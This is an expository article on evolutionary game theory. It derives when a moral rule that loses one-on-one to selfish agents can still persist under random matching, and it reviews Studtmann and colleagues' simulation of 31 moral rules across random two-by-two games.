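# Can prosocial moral rules persist alongside selfish agents under random matching?

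## What are the agents, the games and the selection process?

Evolutionary game theory is the study of populations whose members play games with one another and become more or less common according to what they earn. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price developed its central ideas in the early 1970s, when they were studying why animals so often settle fights without serious injury. Economists and philosophers later used it to study cooperation and morality. In some of that work, the population has two types of agent. Moral agents follow a moral rule, a fixed way of evaluating the outcomes of any game, while selfish agents maximise their own gain. If moral agents earn less than their selfish partners whenever the two meet, it seems that the moral agents should die out.

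A strategy that never earns more than its opponent can still spread. The hawk-dove game, which Maynard Smith and Price analysed in 1973, shows this without involving morality. Two animals want a resource worth 4. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injured hawk loses 6. A dove retreats as soon as its opponent attacks. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 4 and the dove gets 0. Two doves share the resource and get 2 each. Two hawks fight, and since each is as likely to gain 4 as to lose 6, each averages −1. A dove therefore never earns more than the animal it meets. But a single dove in a population of hawks earns 0 in every encounter, while the hawks earn −1 from fighting each other, so doves become more common until they make up a third of the population.

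Studtmann, Gouri Suresh and Wiedenbeck (2024), in *Morality*, pose the same puzzle for moral rules, which may lose every direct contest with selfishness and still keep a share of the population because selfish agents also have to deal with one another. Their agents are more flexible than hawks and doves. A hawk always fights, whereas a selfish agent picks the action with the highest payoff for itself in each game. A model of such agents has to specify the games, how a pair of agents settles on its actions, and how payoffs change the population.

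### Four kinds of game

In each game, two players choose at the same time between the same two actions. The games are symmetric, meaning that a player's payoff depends only on their own action and the other player's, not on which player they are, so four payoffs are enough to describe any game.

| | Partner takes action 1 | Partner takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes action 1 | A | B |
| Agent takes action 2 | C | D |

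Each entry is the agent's own payoff. If the agent takes action 1 and its partner takes action 2, the agent gets B and the partner gets C.

An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what its partner does. A selfish agent compares A with C if its partner takes action 1, and B with D if its partner takes action 2. The results of these two comparisons determine the kind of game. In the examples below, the last two columns show the action that a selfish agent would choose.

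| Game | A | B | C | D | Best response to action 1 | Best response to action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dominant action | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Stag hunt (coordination) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hawk-dove (anti-coordination) | 2 | 0 | 4 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

An action is dominant if it is the best response to everything the partner might do. In the game with a shared dominant action, both players take action 1 and get 3 each. Selfishness does no harm in this game because 3 is the most that either player could get from any outcome.

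The prisoner's dilemma also has a dominant action, but here it does harm. Action 1 is usually called "cooperate" and action 2 "defect". A defector gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against another defector, so two selfish agents both defect and get 1 each, although both would get 3 by cooperating. Any game with C > A > D > B is a prisoner's dilemma. So is any game with B > D > A > C, which is the same game with the action labels swapped.

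The stag hunt has no dominant action. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) describes it as a choice between hunting hare, which gives a certain payoff of 1, and hunting stag, which pays more but only if both hunters do it. With the numbers above, an agent does best by matching its partner's action. In hawk-dove, where action 1 is dove and action 2 is hawk, it does best by choosing the opposite action.

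### Where a pair of agents settles

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither player could gain by changing only its own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has exactly one, in which both players defect. The stag hunt has two in which neither player randomises, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare.

Hawk-dove also has two equilibria of this sort, but the players take different actions in them. If one plays hawk and the other dove, the dove would fall from 0 to −1 by fighting back, and the hawk would fall from 4 to 2 by yielding. Neither wants to move. (The entry on the game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) lists no equilibrium without randomising, which is true only if both players must do the same thing.)

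Both games have a further equilibrium in which the players do randomise. In a mixed equilibrium, each player chooses its probabilities so that the other is indifferent between its two actions. Suppose that the partner in hawk-dove plays dove with probability p. Playing dove then earns 2p on average, and playing hawk earns 4p − (1 − p). The two are equal when p = 1/3. If both players yield a third of the time and fight two thirds of the time, neither can improve on it. The general formula for the probability of action 1 is

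p = (D − B) / (A − B − C + D),

and for the stag hunt above it gives a probability of 1/4 for hunting stag.

Players do badly in these mixed equilibria. In hawk-dove, the two players fight in four encounters out of nine, and each earns 2/3 on average. If one yielded to the other, they would average 2. In the stag hunt, the mixed equilibrium pays each hunter 1, no better than if both had hunted hare, when 4 each was possible. So what selfish agents earn from each other depends heavily on which equilibrium they reach, and the definition of a Nash equilibrium does not settle that. Theorists have proposed refinements to narrow the choice, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are now so many that in a good number of games every equilibrium has some refinement that would justify it. Calculating how selfish agents fare therefore requires an assumption about equilibrium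 selection, meaning which equilibrium a pair plays when the game has several.

### What an agent acts on and what it gains

The tables show material payoffs, which are what an agent gains from an encounter. A selfish agent acts on these payoffs. Other agents act on what economists call utility, which can differ from the material payoff.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that values the average of the two players' payoffs rates mutual cooperation at 3, mutual defection at 1, and an outcome where only one player cooperates at 2.5, the average of 5 and 0. Cooperating is therefore its best response to either action. A selfish partner defects. Each agent is then making its best response by its own standard, so the pair is at a Nash equilibrium, though two selfish agents would never reach it. The first agent values this outcome at 2.5, but its own payoff is 0.

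Selection acts on material payoffs. A rule becomes more common when those who hold it leave more offspring, attract more imitators or command more resources, and an agent's satisfaction with the outcome brings none of these. Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, therefore give each player two payoff tables. The first holds the material payoffs, which determine reproductive success. The second adds a bonus to some outcomes to represent a moral principle, and the player uses only this table to choose. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, take the same approach and credit it to Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari, who pioneered it in 1992. Economists call it indirect evolution because selection changes behaviour by changing preferences.

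Agents that aim at material payoff often end up with the most of it, but not always, because what an agent cares about can change what its partner does. Alger gives an example in which two people fish in the same lake. Someone who puts in effort x while the other puts in effort y earns (10 − y/2)x − x², so each person's effort slightly reduces the other's earnings. Two people who care only about their own earnings each put in 4 and earn 16. A spiteful person subtracts half of the other's earnings from their own when judging an outcome. If a spiteful person replaces one of the two, and both know whom they are dealing with, the spiteful one fishes harder, at about 4.52, and the other cuts back to about 3.87. The spiteful one then earns just over 16.02. The gain is tiny, and it exists only because the partner anticipates the spite and fishes less, but it is enough for a few spiteful people to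 spread through a population of people who maximise their own earnings.

### Random matching and the replicator equation

Under random matching, every agent is equally likely to meet any other, regardless of type. If 30 per cent of a large population are doves, a dove and a hawk each have a 30 per cent chance of meeting a dove next. This makes it harder for cooperative types to persist, because they meet other cooperators no more often than selfish types do.

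Write w(X,Y) for the average material payoff of an agent of type X that meets one of type Y, and let x be the share of type X in a population that contains only these two types. Under random matching their average earnings are

- type X: x·w(X,X) + (1 − x)·w(X,Y)
- type Y: x·w(Y,X) + (1 − x)·w(Y,Y)

The standard model of what happens next is the replicator equation, in which a type's share grows in proportion to the gap between its earnings and the average for the whole population. With two types it reduces to

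rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × (earnings of X − earnings of Y).

The factor x(1 − x) is zero when either type is absent, so this kind of selection can spread a type only if it is already present.

When doves make up a share x of a population of hawks and doves, a dove earns 2x and a hawk earns 5x − 1, so the doves' advantage is 1 − 3x. At a share of 10 per cent, doves earn 0.2 and hawks −0.5, so doves spread. At 60 per cent, doves earn 1.2 and hawks 2, so doves decline. The population settles at a stable mix of one third doves, where both types earn 2/3, and returns there after a disturbance in either direction.

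One third is also the probability of playing dove in the mixed equilibrium, because a hawk or dove that draws its partner at random from this population faces the same odds as a player whose partner randomises. In the population, however, each animal does the same thing every time.

*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) sorts the possible outcomes for two types into four cases. Hawk-dove is an example of coexistence. A prisoner's dilemma between fixed cooperators and fixed defectors leads to dominance. With the numbers above, defectors earn 1 + x more than cooperators at every share x, so they take over. Average earnings fall from 3 to 1 as this happens, and the equation doesn't prevent it because it compares the types only with each other, not with what the population could have earned. The stag hunt gives bistability. Stag hunters take over if they start above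 a quarter of the population and disappear if they start below it. A mix can exist at exactly one quarter, but any disturbance destroys it. The fourth case is neutrality, where the two types always earn the same and selection favours neither.

The equation applies to rules as well as to fixed actions. If X and Y are ways of evaluating games, then w(X,Y) is an average over all the games in which the two kinds of agent meet and over the equilibria they play in those games. A rule may lead to different actions in different games, but the equation depends on this behaviour only through four such averages.

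### Evolutionary stability

An older definition of a lasting outcome uses no equation of motion. Suppose a whole population uses strategy s and a few newcomers arrive with strategy t. Almost every encounter is then with a user of s, so the first comparison is between how well s and t do against s. If s earns more against s than t does, the newcomers fail. If they earn the same, the rare encounters with newcomers determine the outcome, and s must do better against t than t does against itself. A strategy that passes this test against every alternative is an evolutionarily stable strategy.

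Defection passes the test in the prisoner's dilemma, and stag and hare both pass it in the stag hunt. In hawk-dove, neither pure action passes, because a hawk earns 4 among doves that earn 2, and a dove earns 0 among hawks that earn −1. The mixed strategy that plays dove a third of the time does pass. In a population that uses it, every alternative earns the same as it does. But against an alternative that plays dove with probability q, it earns 3(q − 1/3)² more than the alternative earns against itself, which is positive unless q is 1/3.

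Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, pointed out that a stable population of this sort can consist of members who all randomise in the same way or of fixed types in the right proportions. The second form is the relevant one for moral rules, because the question is what share of agents holds each rule. The paper also includes a proof by John Haigh that a game with two pure strategies always has an evolutionarily stable strategy, whereas a game with three may have none. A simulated population playing one such game cycled without settling. A contest between one moral rule and selfishness is therefore much easier to analyse than a contest among several rules.

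All of this describes very large populations. In a small one, chance will eventually eliminate one of the types, even where the replicator equation predicts coexistence. Traulsen and Hauert note that in such cases the average time until this happens grows exponentially with population size. With a few hundred agents or more, a stable mix may last so long that the eventual loss hardly matters, but with ten agents it may not last at all.

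### What "selection" can mean

In biology, selection works through reproduction. Maynard Smith thought this made game theory easier to apply to animals than to people. To analyse a human conflict, one has to put money, injury and death on a single scale of utility, which is hard to do. For animals, each outcome can be measured by its contribution to reproductive success.

Selection can also work through imitation. Suppose each agent occasionally picks another at random and compares their latest payoffs. If the other did better, the agent copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that this imitation rule produces the replicator equation without births or deaths. The exact form of the imitation rule matters little when there are two strategies. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019) covers an imitation process that differs from the replicator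 equation and finds the same pattern of outcomes: a dominant strategy takes over, coordination games end with everyone using the same strategy, and anti-coordination games end with a mix of strategies.

A designer who runs many software agents may also do the selecting, by replacing the poor earners with copies of the good ones. If the designer replaces them gradually, at a rate that depends on the gap in earnings, the replicator equation describes the result. The payoffs in the model must then be whatever the designer measures, which may not be what the agents gain from each other. The speed of replacement also matters. If the designer compared hawks and doves once, when doves were at 60 per cent, and deleted every agent of the type that was behind, only hawks would be left, each earning −1.

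## When can a rule that loses to selfishness one-on-one still survive?

Doves lose to hawks one-on-one but survive among them, because a dove earns more against a hawk than another hawk would. The same kind of comparison determines whether a moral rule can survive among selfish agents.

Let M be a moral rule and S be selfishness, and let w(X,Y) be the average payoff to an agent of type X when matched with an agent of type Y. The moral rule loses one-on-one if w(S,M) is greater than w(M,S), that is, if the selfish agent earns more on average when the two types meet.

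The calculation below treats these four averages as fixed while the population changes. This is reasonable if every agent knows which rule its partner follows, because its behaviour then depends on its partner and not on how common each rule is.

### Deriving the stable mix

Let x be the share of moral agents. The earlier formulas for average earnings under random matching apply, with M and S in place of X and Y. Subtracting the selfish agents' earnings from the moral agents', and grouping the terms by partner, gives the moral agents' advantage:

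(1 − x)·[w(M,S) − w(S,S)] − x·[w(S,M) − w(M,M)]

The first bracket compares what the two types earn from a selfish partner. When moral agents are very rare, almost every partner is selfish, so only this bracket matters. If it is positive (the entry condition, w(M,S) > w(S,S)), the few moral agents earn more than the selfish majority and start to spread.

The second bracket compares what moral and selfish agents earn from a moral partner. If it is positive, a few selfish agents can enter a population of moral ones.

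Call the first bracket g and the second h. The two types earn the same when (1 − x)g = xh, which means that the ratio of moral to selfish agents is g to h. The moral share is then

x* = g / (g + h) = [w(M,S) − w(S,S)] / {[w(M,S) − w(S,S)] + [w(S,M) − w(M,M)]}.

If g and h are both positive, x* lies between 0 and 1 and the mix is stable. When the moral share is below x*, moral agents earn more and become more common, and when it is above x*, selfish agents earn more and the moral share falls.

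### Why the one-on-one result drops out

Each bracket in the formula compares what the two types earn from the same kind of partner. One bracket compares w(M,S) with w(S,S), and the other compares w(S,M) with w(M,M). The formula never compares w(M,S) with w(S,M) directly. A moral agent that earns 2 against a selfish partner who earns 4 has therefore lost the encounter, but it has still helped the moral rule spread if a selfish agent in its place would have earned only 1.

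Hauert and Miękisz (2018), in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, point out that under the replicator equation, adding the same fixed amount to what both types earn from one kind of partner does not change the population mix. Take the payoffs 3, 2, 4, 1, in the order w(M,M), w(M,S), w(S,M), w(S,S). Here g and h are both 1, so the population settles at half and half. If everyone earns 3 more from a selfish partner, w(M,S) rises to 5 and w(S,S) to 4. The moral agent used to lose one-on-one by 2 to 4 and now wins by 5 to 4, but the mix is still half and half because both types meet selfish partners equally often and so gain equally.

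### Four possible outcomes

The moral agents' advantage changes linearly with their share of the population, from g when they are very rare to −h when nearly everyone is moral, so the signs of g and h alone determine the outcome. In all four examples below, the moral rule loses one-on-one.

| w(M,M) | w(M,S) | w(S,M) | w(S,S) | g | h | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Coexistence, with half the agents moral |
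| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Moral agents take over |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | −1 | 2 | Moral agents die out |
| 30 | 9 | 14 | 10 | −1 | −16 | Depends on whether the moral share starts above 1/17 |

In the first example, moral agents earn 2 + x and selfish agents earn 1 + 3x, where x is the share of moral agents in the population. Moral agents earn more when they are rare, but as x grows, selfish earnings rise three times as fast as moral earnings, and the two are equal when x reaches one half.

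The second example changes only the payoffs from meeting a moral partner. A moral agent earns 4 from such a partner and a selfish agent earns 3, so selfish agents gain no advantage over moral agents as moral agents become common. Moral agents earn exactly 1 more than selfish agents on average, whatever their share of the population. They therefore take over, even though a moral agent earns less than a selfish one whenever the two are matched.

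The third example is the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which moral agents always cooperate and selfish agents always defect. The moral rule fails the entry condition, and a moral agent also does worse than a selfish one when matched with a moral partner.

The last example uses a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, but each pair plays it ten times. The "moral" agents play tit-for-tat: they cooperate in the first round and then copy their partner's last move. Two of them cooperate throughout and earn 30 each. Against a partner who always defects, tit-for-tat earns nothing in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9, while the defector earns 14. Two defectors earn 10 each. Tit-for-tat therefore loses one-on-one and fails the entry condition, but only by 1 (9 against 10), whereas a lone defector among tit-for-tat players earns 16 less than they do. The formula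 for x* still gives the share of tit-for-tat players at which the two types earn the same, here 1/17, or about 6 per cent. This share is now a threshold instead of a stable mix, so tit-for-tat takes over if it starts above it and disappears if it starts below.

A rule must therefore meet the entry condition to spread from a few agents. A rule that fails it can still last if it is already common, provided h is negative.

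These outcomes also assume that there are only two rules. A third rule may be able to invade a mix that is stable between two. In *A Heterogeneous Evolutionarily Stable Population of Moral and Selfish Individuals*, Ayoubi and Thurm look for mixes of two types that a rare third type cannot disturb. In their model, agents do not know each other's types and may be more likely to meet their own type. Such mixes exist in symmetric games with two actions, but the types they contain depend on the game.

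### Moral agents need not do well with each other

Studtmann and colleagues at one point give two conditions for a moral rule to establish itself. The rule must earn more from selfish agents than selfish agents earn from each other, and moral pairs must earn more than selfish pairs (w(M,M) > w(S,S)). Later in the paper, they rely on the first condition alone.

If the entry condition holds, moral agents earn more than selfish ones whenever they are rare enough, so selection cannot eliminate them. A low w(M,M) makes h larger and the moral share smaller, but the share stays above zero.

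One example is a rule of always giving way. Two agents who follow it might waste time waiting for each other and earn only 1 each. When one of them meets a selfish agent, the one that gives way earns 3 and the selfish agent earns 4. Two selfish agents get in each other's way and earn 2 each. Moral pairs therefore do worse than selfish pairs, and the moral rule also loses one-on-one. But g is 1 and h is 3, so a quarter of the population ends up following the rule. Everyone then earns 2.5 on average, which is more than either type could earn in a population of its own.

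Nor does the extra condition help a rule that fails to enter. Cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma earn 3 from each other, compared with 1 for defectors, and they die out anyway. (In the simulations by Studtmann and colleagues, utilitarian agents are in the same position.)

The condition means that a population of only moral agents would earn more than a population of only selfish ones. When there is a threshold, the all-moral population is therefore the richer of the two stable outcomes. When the moral rule dies out, selection leaves the population poorer than it would have been if everyone had been moral. If a rule takes over despite losing one-on-one, the condition holds automatically, because w(M,M) > w(S,M) > w(M,S) > w(S,S).

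When the types coexist, neither of these uniform populations lasts, so we learn little about the mix by comparing them. The mix earns more than an all-moral population if w(M,S) is greater than w(M,M), as with the rule of giving way. Otherwise it earns the same or less. In the half-and-half example, everyone earns 2.5, while an all-moral population would earn 3.

### Selfish agents gain from the mix too

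At the stable mix, a selfish agent earns

w(S,S) + x*·[w(S,M) − w(S,S)].

If a rule meets the entry condition and loses one-on-one, then w(S,M) > w(M,S) > w(S,S). The bracket is then positive, so selfish agents earn more in the mix than they would among themselves. In the half-and-half example, their earnings rise from 1 to 2.5.

When a moral agent gets 2 and a selfish agent gets 4, the moral agent loses the encounter, but both get more than the 1 that each selfish agent gets from another. Since both types earn the same at the stable mix, these encounters leave the whole population better off than when it was entirely selfish, whether or not moral agents do well with each other.

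### The correction for small populations

A single moral agent has almost no effect on what selfish agents earn in a very large population, but it noticeably affects their earnings in a small one. This effect matters because the moral agent has to outperform them.

Suppose that there are N agents, only one of them moral, and that each is equally likely to meet any of the others. The moral agent always meets a selfish one and earns w(M,S). A selfish agent has N − 1 possible partners, of whom one is moral and N − 2 are selfish, so it earns

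w(S,S) + [w(S,M) − w(S,S)] / (N − 1).

The moral agent earns more only if

w(M,S) − w(S,S) > [w(S,M) − w(S,S)] / (N − 1).

The left side is g, the gain that must be positive under the ordinary entry condition. The right side is the average gain to selfish agents from having one moral agent among them. With only two agents, the condition reduces to w(M,S) > w(S,M), so the moral agent must earn more than the selfish agent when they meet. As the number of agents N grows, the right side shrinks towards zero and the condition approaches the ordinary one.

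With the payoffs 3, 2, 4, 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is 3/(N − 1), so a single moral agent has an advantage when N is at least 5. The required population can be much larger if the gain from entering is small. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) gives an example with the payoffs 3.1, 1.02, 3, 1. In a very large population, the first strategy takes over, although it loses one-on-one by 1.02 to 3. However, its gain from entering is only 0.02, while a selfish agent gains 2 from meeting it, so a single newcomer has an advantage only if there are at least 102 agents.

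Small numbers also change the mix itself. An agent cannot meet itself, so a moral agent has one fewer moral partner available than a selfish agent does, and one more selfish partner. Taylor and colleagues show that this adjusts the comparison by an amount that depends on w(M,M) − w(S,S), divided by N. In the notation used here, the two types earn the same at a moral share of

x* − [w(M,M) − w(S,S)] / [N(g + h)].

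In the half-and-half example, the moral share is 49 per cent in a population of 100 and 40 per cent in a population of 10. Studtmann and colleagues' added condition, that moral pairs earn more than selfish pairs, lowers the moral share in a small population. The more moral pairs earn relative to selfish pairs, the more each moral agent loses by having one fewer possible moral partner than a selfish agent has.

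Chance can also sometimes help a rule that fails the entry condition. One tit-for-tat player among defectors will never reach the 6 per cent threshold in a very large population, but in a smaller one its descendants may pass it by luck. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues compare the probability that a single newcomer's descendants take over a population of size N with 1/N, the probability for a newcomer with no advantage or disadvantage. If payoffs affect reproduction only weakly and the population is sufficiently large, the newcomer's probability exceeds 1/N when the threshold is below one third. In the ten-round game, their condition for exceeding 1/N holds from N = 4.

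Traulsen and Hauert offer an intuitive explanation for the one-third figure. Over the course of an invasion, a newcomer's descendants have on average a third of their encounters with their own type. A strategy that does better than its rival at that share therefore has better odds of taking over than a neutral one, even though it starts at a disadvantage.

Nowak and colleagues find that tit-for-tat has its best odds in populations of intermediate size. In very small populations, helping a partner means helping a competitor, and in very large ones, selection against the few reciprocators is too strong for chance to overcome.

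### What happens if agents copy the partner who beat them

The replicator equation assumes that agents competing to spread their rules have not just played each other. Under the imitation rule described earlier, an agent compares its payoff with that of a random member of the population. Suppose instead that it compares its payoff with that of the partner it just played, and copies that partner with a probability proportional to how much more the partner earned.

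When two agents of the same type meet, copying changes nothing. Only meetings between a moral and a selfish agent can alter the population, and in these the selfish agent has earned more on average. The moral share therefore changes at the rate

x(1 − x)·[w(M,S) − w(S,M)],

which is negative at every share if the rule loses one-on-one. What selfish agents earn from each other no longer matters, because they never compare those earnings with a moral agent's. Moral agents die out in all four examples in the table, including the one where they would otherwise have taken over.

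*Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) shows the effect in a hawk-dove game where the replicator equation predicts equal numbers of hawks and doves. If success depends only on the result of each encounter, hawks replace all the doves and end up earning −1/2 each. A knockout tournament selects in the same way, since a player only has to beat its current opponent.

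Most real processes probably fall somewhere in between. Morgan and Steiglitz give the result of the pairwise encounter a weight α and the usual average earnings a weight 1 − α. The moral agents' advantage then becomes

(1 − α)·[(1 − x)g − xh] − α·[w(S,M) − w(M,S)].

For the payoffs 3, 2, 4, 1, the stable moral share is then 1/2 − α/(1 − α). It falls to 39 per cent when α is 0.1 and reaches zero when α is one third. In the second example, the moral rule can still take over at larger values of α because its one-on-one loss is only 1, but it dies out once α exceeds one half.

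Morgan and Steiglitz also simulated a population of 1,000 hawks and doves. It settled at 667 hawks when α was 0 and 815 when α was 0.1. When α was 0.2, no doves were left. So a fairly small weight on pairwise results can eliminate a type that would survive under the replicator equation.

The weight α can be interpreted in terms of how many encounters each agent has before anyone copies anyone else. Hauert and Miękisz consider agents that have k encounters each, one of which is with the agent they will be compared with, and this is equivalent to setting α to 1/k. In the half-and-half example, moral agents disappear if k is three or less. They make up a sixth of the population when k is four and 40 per cent when k is eleven.

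The same overlap helps explain a result about populations on a grid, where each individual plays and competes with its neighbours. In the snowdrift game, a version of hawk-dove in which two stranded drivers can each shovel or leave the work to the other, a grid sometimes supports fewer cooperators than the replicator equation predicts. This is puzzling because neighbours tend to be of the same type, which should help cooperators. Hauert and Miękisz attribute the shortfall to competition between individuals who have just played each other. When they compared the grid with an unstructured population that had the same overlap, the grid always had more cooperators.

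Morgan and Steiglitz expect α to be small in biology, where an animal's success usually depends on many encounters. At an α of 0.05, the half-and-half mix would still be about 45 per cent moral.

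## Which moral rules pass the test across a wide range of games?

Whether a moral rule meets the entry condition depends on which games its holders play. A rule may do well in stag hunts and badly in prisoner's dilemmas, so the four averages in the formula mean little without a specified set of games. Studtmann and colleagues chose a very wide set, all symmetric two-player, two-action games, with random payoffs. They simulated 31 rules in these games, pairing each rule with itself and every other rule.

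Their paper is an unfinished draft. The first page is dated August 2024 and marked "Preliminary and Incomplete", with a request not to cite or circulate the paper. Studtmann and colleagues posted the draft on PhilArchive in 2025, and the record there lists no later version. The draft contains a few slips, including the abstract's count of 32 rules and a population share that doesn't match the payoffs in the appendix. But the appendix gives the average payoffs for every pairing, so readers can recompute the shares, and exact calculation confirms several of the averages.

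### Five ways to value an outcome

The simulation starts from five base rules, which value the outcomes of a game as follows.

| Rule | Both take action 1 | Agent takes 1, partner takes 2 | Agent takes 2, partner takes 1 | Both take action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | A | B | C | D |
| Universalising | A | A | D | D |
| Utilitarian | A | (B + C)/2 | (B + C)/2 | D |
| Empathetic | A | C | B | D |
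| Maximin | A | smaller of B and C | smaller of B and C | D |

An agent following the universalising rule, which the draft calls Kantian or deontological, values each action by the payoff it would get if both players took that action. Alger and Weibull's formula takes a weighted average of this hypothetical payoff and the agent's actual one, and the universalising rule is the extreme case that puts all the weight on the hypothetical payoff. A utilitarian agent values the average of the two players' payoffs, an empathetic agent values only its partner's payoff, and a maximin agent values the payoff of whichever player does worse.

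In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, the universalising agent compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. The utilitarian and empathetic agents also cooperate, whatever their partner does. The maximin agent rates the four outcomes at 3, 0, 0 and 1, so it cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector.

The universalising and utilitarian rules can prescribe different actions in the stag hunt. Suppose each player gets 4 if both hunt stag, 1 for hunting hare, and 0 for hunting stag alone. A universalising agent always hunts stag, because 4 is more than the 1 each player would get if both hunted hare. A utilitarian agent hunts hare if its partner does, because two hares are worth more in total than one hare and a failed stag hunt. Of the five rules, only the universalising one prescribes an action that doesn't depend on what the partner does.

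### Rules that combine several principles

The other 26 rules cover every combination of two or more of the five principles. *Universalizing and the we* (Studtmann and Gouri Suresh, 2020) introduced the idea for the prisoner's dilemma, with agents who decide whether to universalise. *Angels and devils on our shoulders* (Gouri Suresh and Studtmann, 2025) turned it into a general method. In most economic models, the modeller fixes how much an agent cares about others, and the agent chooses only an action. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann object that this leaves out moral agency, since on Kant's view an agent acts morally only if it also chooses to be moral.

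An agent with a combined rule therefore chooses an action and a principle together. With two actions and two principles, the agent has four options, and it values each one by applying that option's principle to the outcome. A pair of agents then settles on a Nash equilibrium in these options.

Their first example is a prisoner's dilemma between two agents who can each be either empathetic or selfish. An agent that chooses empathy will cooperate, and one that chooses selfishness will defect. With the payoffs above, an agent facing a defector can defect selfishly, which it values at 1, or cooperate out of empathy, which it values at 5 because that is what its partner gets. It cooperates and earns nothing. Facing a cooperator, it can cooperate out of empathy for a value of 3 or defect selfishly for a value of 5, so it defects. There are two equilibria in which one agent exploits the other, and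 both of them value the result at 5. In the third equilibrium, each cooperates with probability

(C − D) / [(C − D) + (C − A)],

which is two thirds here.

Gouri Suresh and Studtmann compared this formula with how often people cooperated in three sets of experiments and found correlations of 0.98, 0.84 and 0.97. Two of these correlations were calculated from only four games each. The correlations suggest that cooperation rises and falls with the payoffs roughly as the formula predicts, but a high correlation is possible even if the predicted rates are far too high or too low. The participants were mostly anonymous to each other, whereas the example assumes the players know each other well enough to feel empathy. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann make no strong empirical claim for the example.

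The second example is a public goods game. Each of n players decides whether to pay one unit into a common pool, which is multiplied by r and shared equally among all players. If the players can choose between universalising and selfishness, each contributes with probability n(r − 1)/[(n − 1)r] in the symmetric equilibrium. When r = 2, this probability is again two thirds for four players, and it falls towards one half as the group grows. The experimental evidence on group size is mixed.

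A combined rule needs a common scale for its principles, and the choice of scale can change what the agent does. Take an agent that can be selfish or utilitarian and meets a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma. If the utilitarian principle is measured by the average payoff, cooperating is worth 3 under either principle and defecting is worth 5 under the selfish one, so the agent defects. If it is measured by the total payoff, cooperating is worth 6 under the utilitarian principle and defecting is still worth 5 under the selfish one, so the agent cooperates. An agent with only the utilitarian principle would act the same way on either scale. Gouri Suresh and Studtmann acknowledge that the modeller has to choose the scale in advance. Their simulation uses averages, and the results for some combined rules could be different with totals.

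### How the simulation works

The 31 rules form 961 ordered pairings, and the program ran 100,000 rounds for each. In every round, it drew A, B, C and D uniformly at random between −1 and 1. It calculated how each agent would value the outcomes, found all the Nash equilibria of the resulting game and recorded the agents' material payoffs. If a game had several equilibria, the program treated them as equally likely.

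This procedure rests on some strong assumptions. Each agent responds to how its partner values the game, so in effect it knows its partner's rule. All equilibria get equal weight, so selfish agents in a typical stag hunt or hawk-dove game play the mixed equilibrium, where they do badly, a third of the time. Studtmann and colleagues defend the uniform distribution as the natural choice when nothing is known about the payoffs, but they accept that it limits their conclusions and plan to try other distributions.

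Studtmann and colleagues leave out asymmetric games because the universalising rule has no clear meaning there. "What if we both did this?" makes sense only if both players face the same options. Alger and Weibull deal with such games by first converting them into symmetric ones, but Studtmann and colleagues think this brings in a concern for consequences that doesn't belong in a deontological rule.

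The simulated averages seem accurate. Two universalising agents always take the same action, whichever gives the larger of A and D. The larger of two random numbers between −1 and 1 averages exactly one third, and the simulation gives 0.3331.

### When everyone follows the same rule

The first ranking shows how well each rule does when both players follow it. The best possible result in any game is the largest of A, D and (B + C)/2, which averages 11/24 over all the random games. In the table and from here on, payoffs are in hundredths, so this average is 45.83.

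| Rule that both players follow | Average payoff | Percentage of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Universalising-or-utilitarian | 43.27 | 94.5 |
| Universalising-or-maximin | 41.28 | 90.2 |
| Universalising, utilitarian or selfish | 40.70 | 88.9 |
| Universalising-or-selfish | 39.44 | 86.0 |
| Universalising, selfish or empathetic | 38.62 | 84.3 |
| Utilitarian-or-selfish | 33.76 | 73.6 |
| Utilitarian | 33.33 | 72.7 |
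| Universalising | 33.31 | 72.7 |
| Selfish | 27.79 | 60.5 |
| Empathetic | 27.78 | 60.5 |
| Maximin | 22.68 | 49.6 |

Every combined rule that includes the universalising principle reaches at least 84 per cent of the maximum, while no rule without it gets above 75 per cent.

Universalising and utilitarian agents earn the same on average, but they fall short in different games. Universalising agents always act alike, so they cannot reach the best result when it requires different actions, such as one agent yielding while the other takes the prize. Utilitarian agents can reach such outcomes, but in a stag hunt they can both end up hunting hare, since neither wants to hunt stag alone.

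The universalising-or-utilitarian rule removes most of both problems. Suppose A is larger than D. If A is also larger than (B + C)/2, an agent can take action 1 on the universalising principle and value it at A whatever its partner does. Action 2 is worth less on either principle, so both agents take action 1 and get the best result. If (B + C)/2 is the largest of the three, each agent wants to do the opposite of what its partner does. Two of the three equilibria then give the best total, and the mixed equilibrium gives a lower one.

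*Heteronomy v. Autonomy* (Gouri Suresh and Studtmann, 2024), an earlier draft, put this rule at 96 per cent of the maximum. An exact calculation that treats the three equilibria as equally likely gives 94.4 per cent, which supports the later figure.

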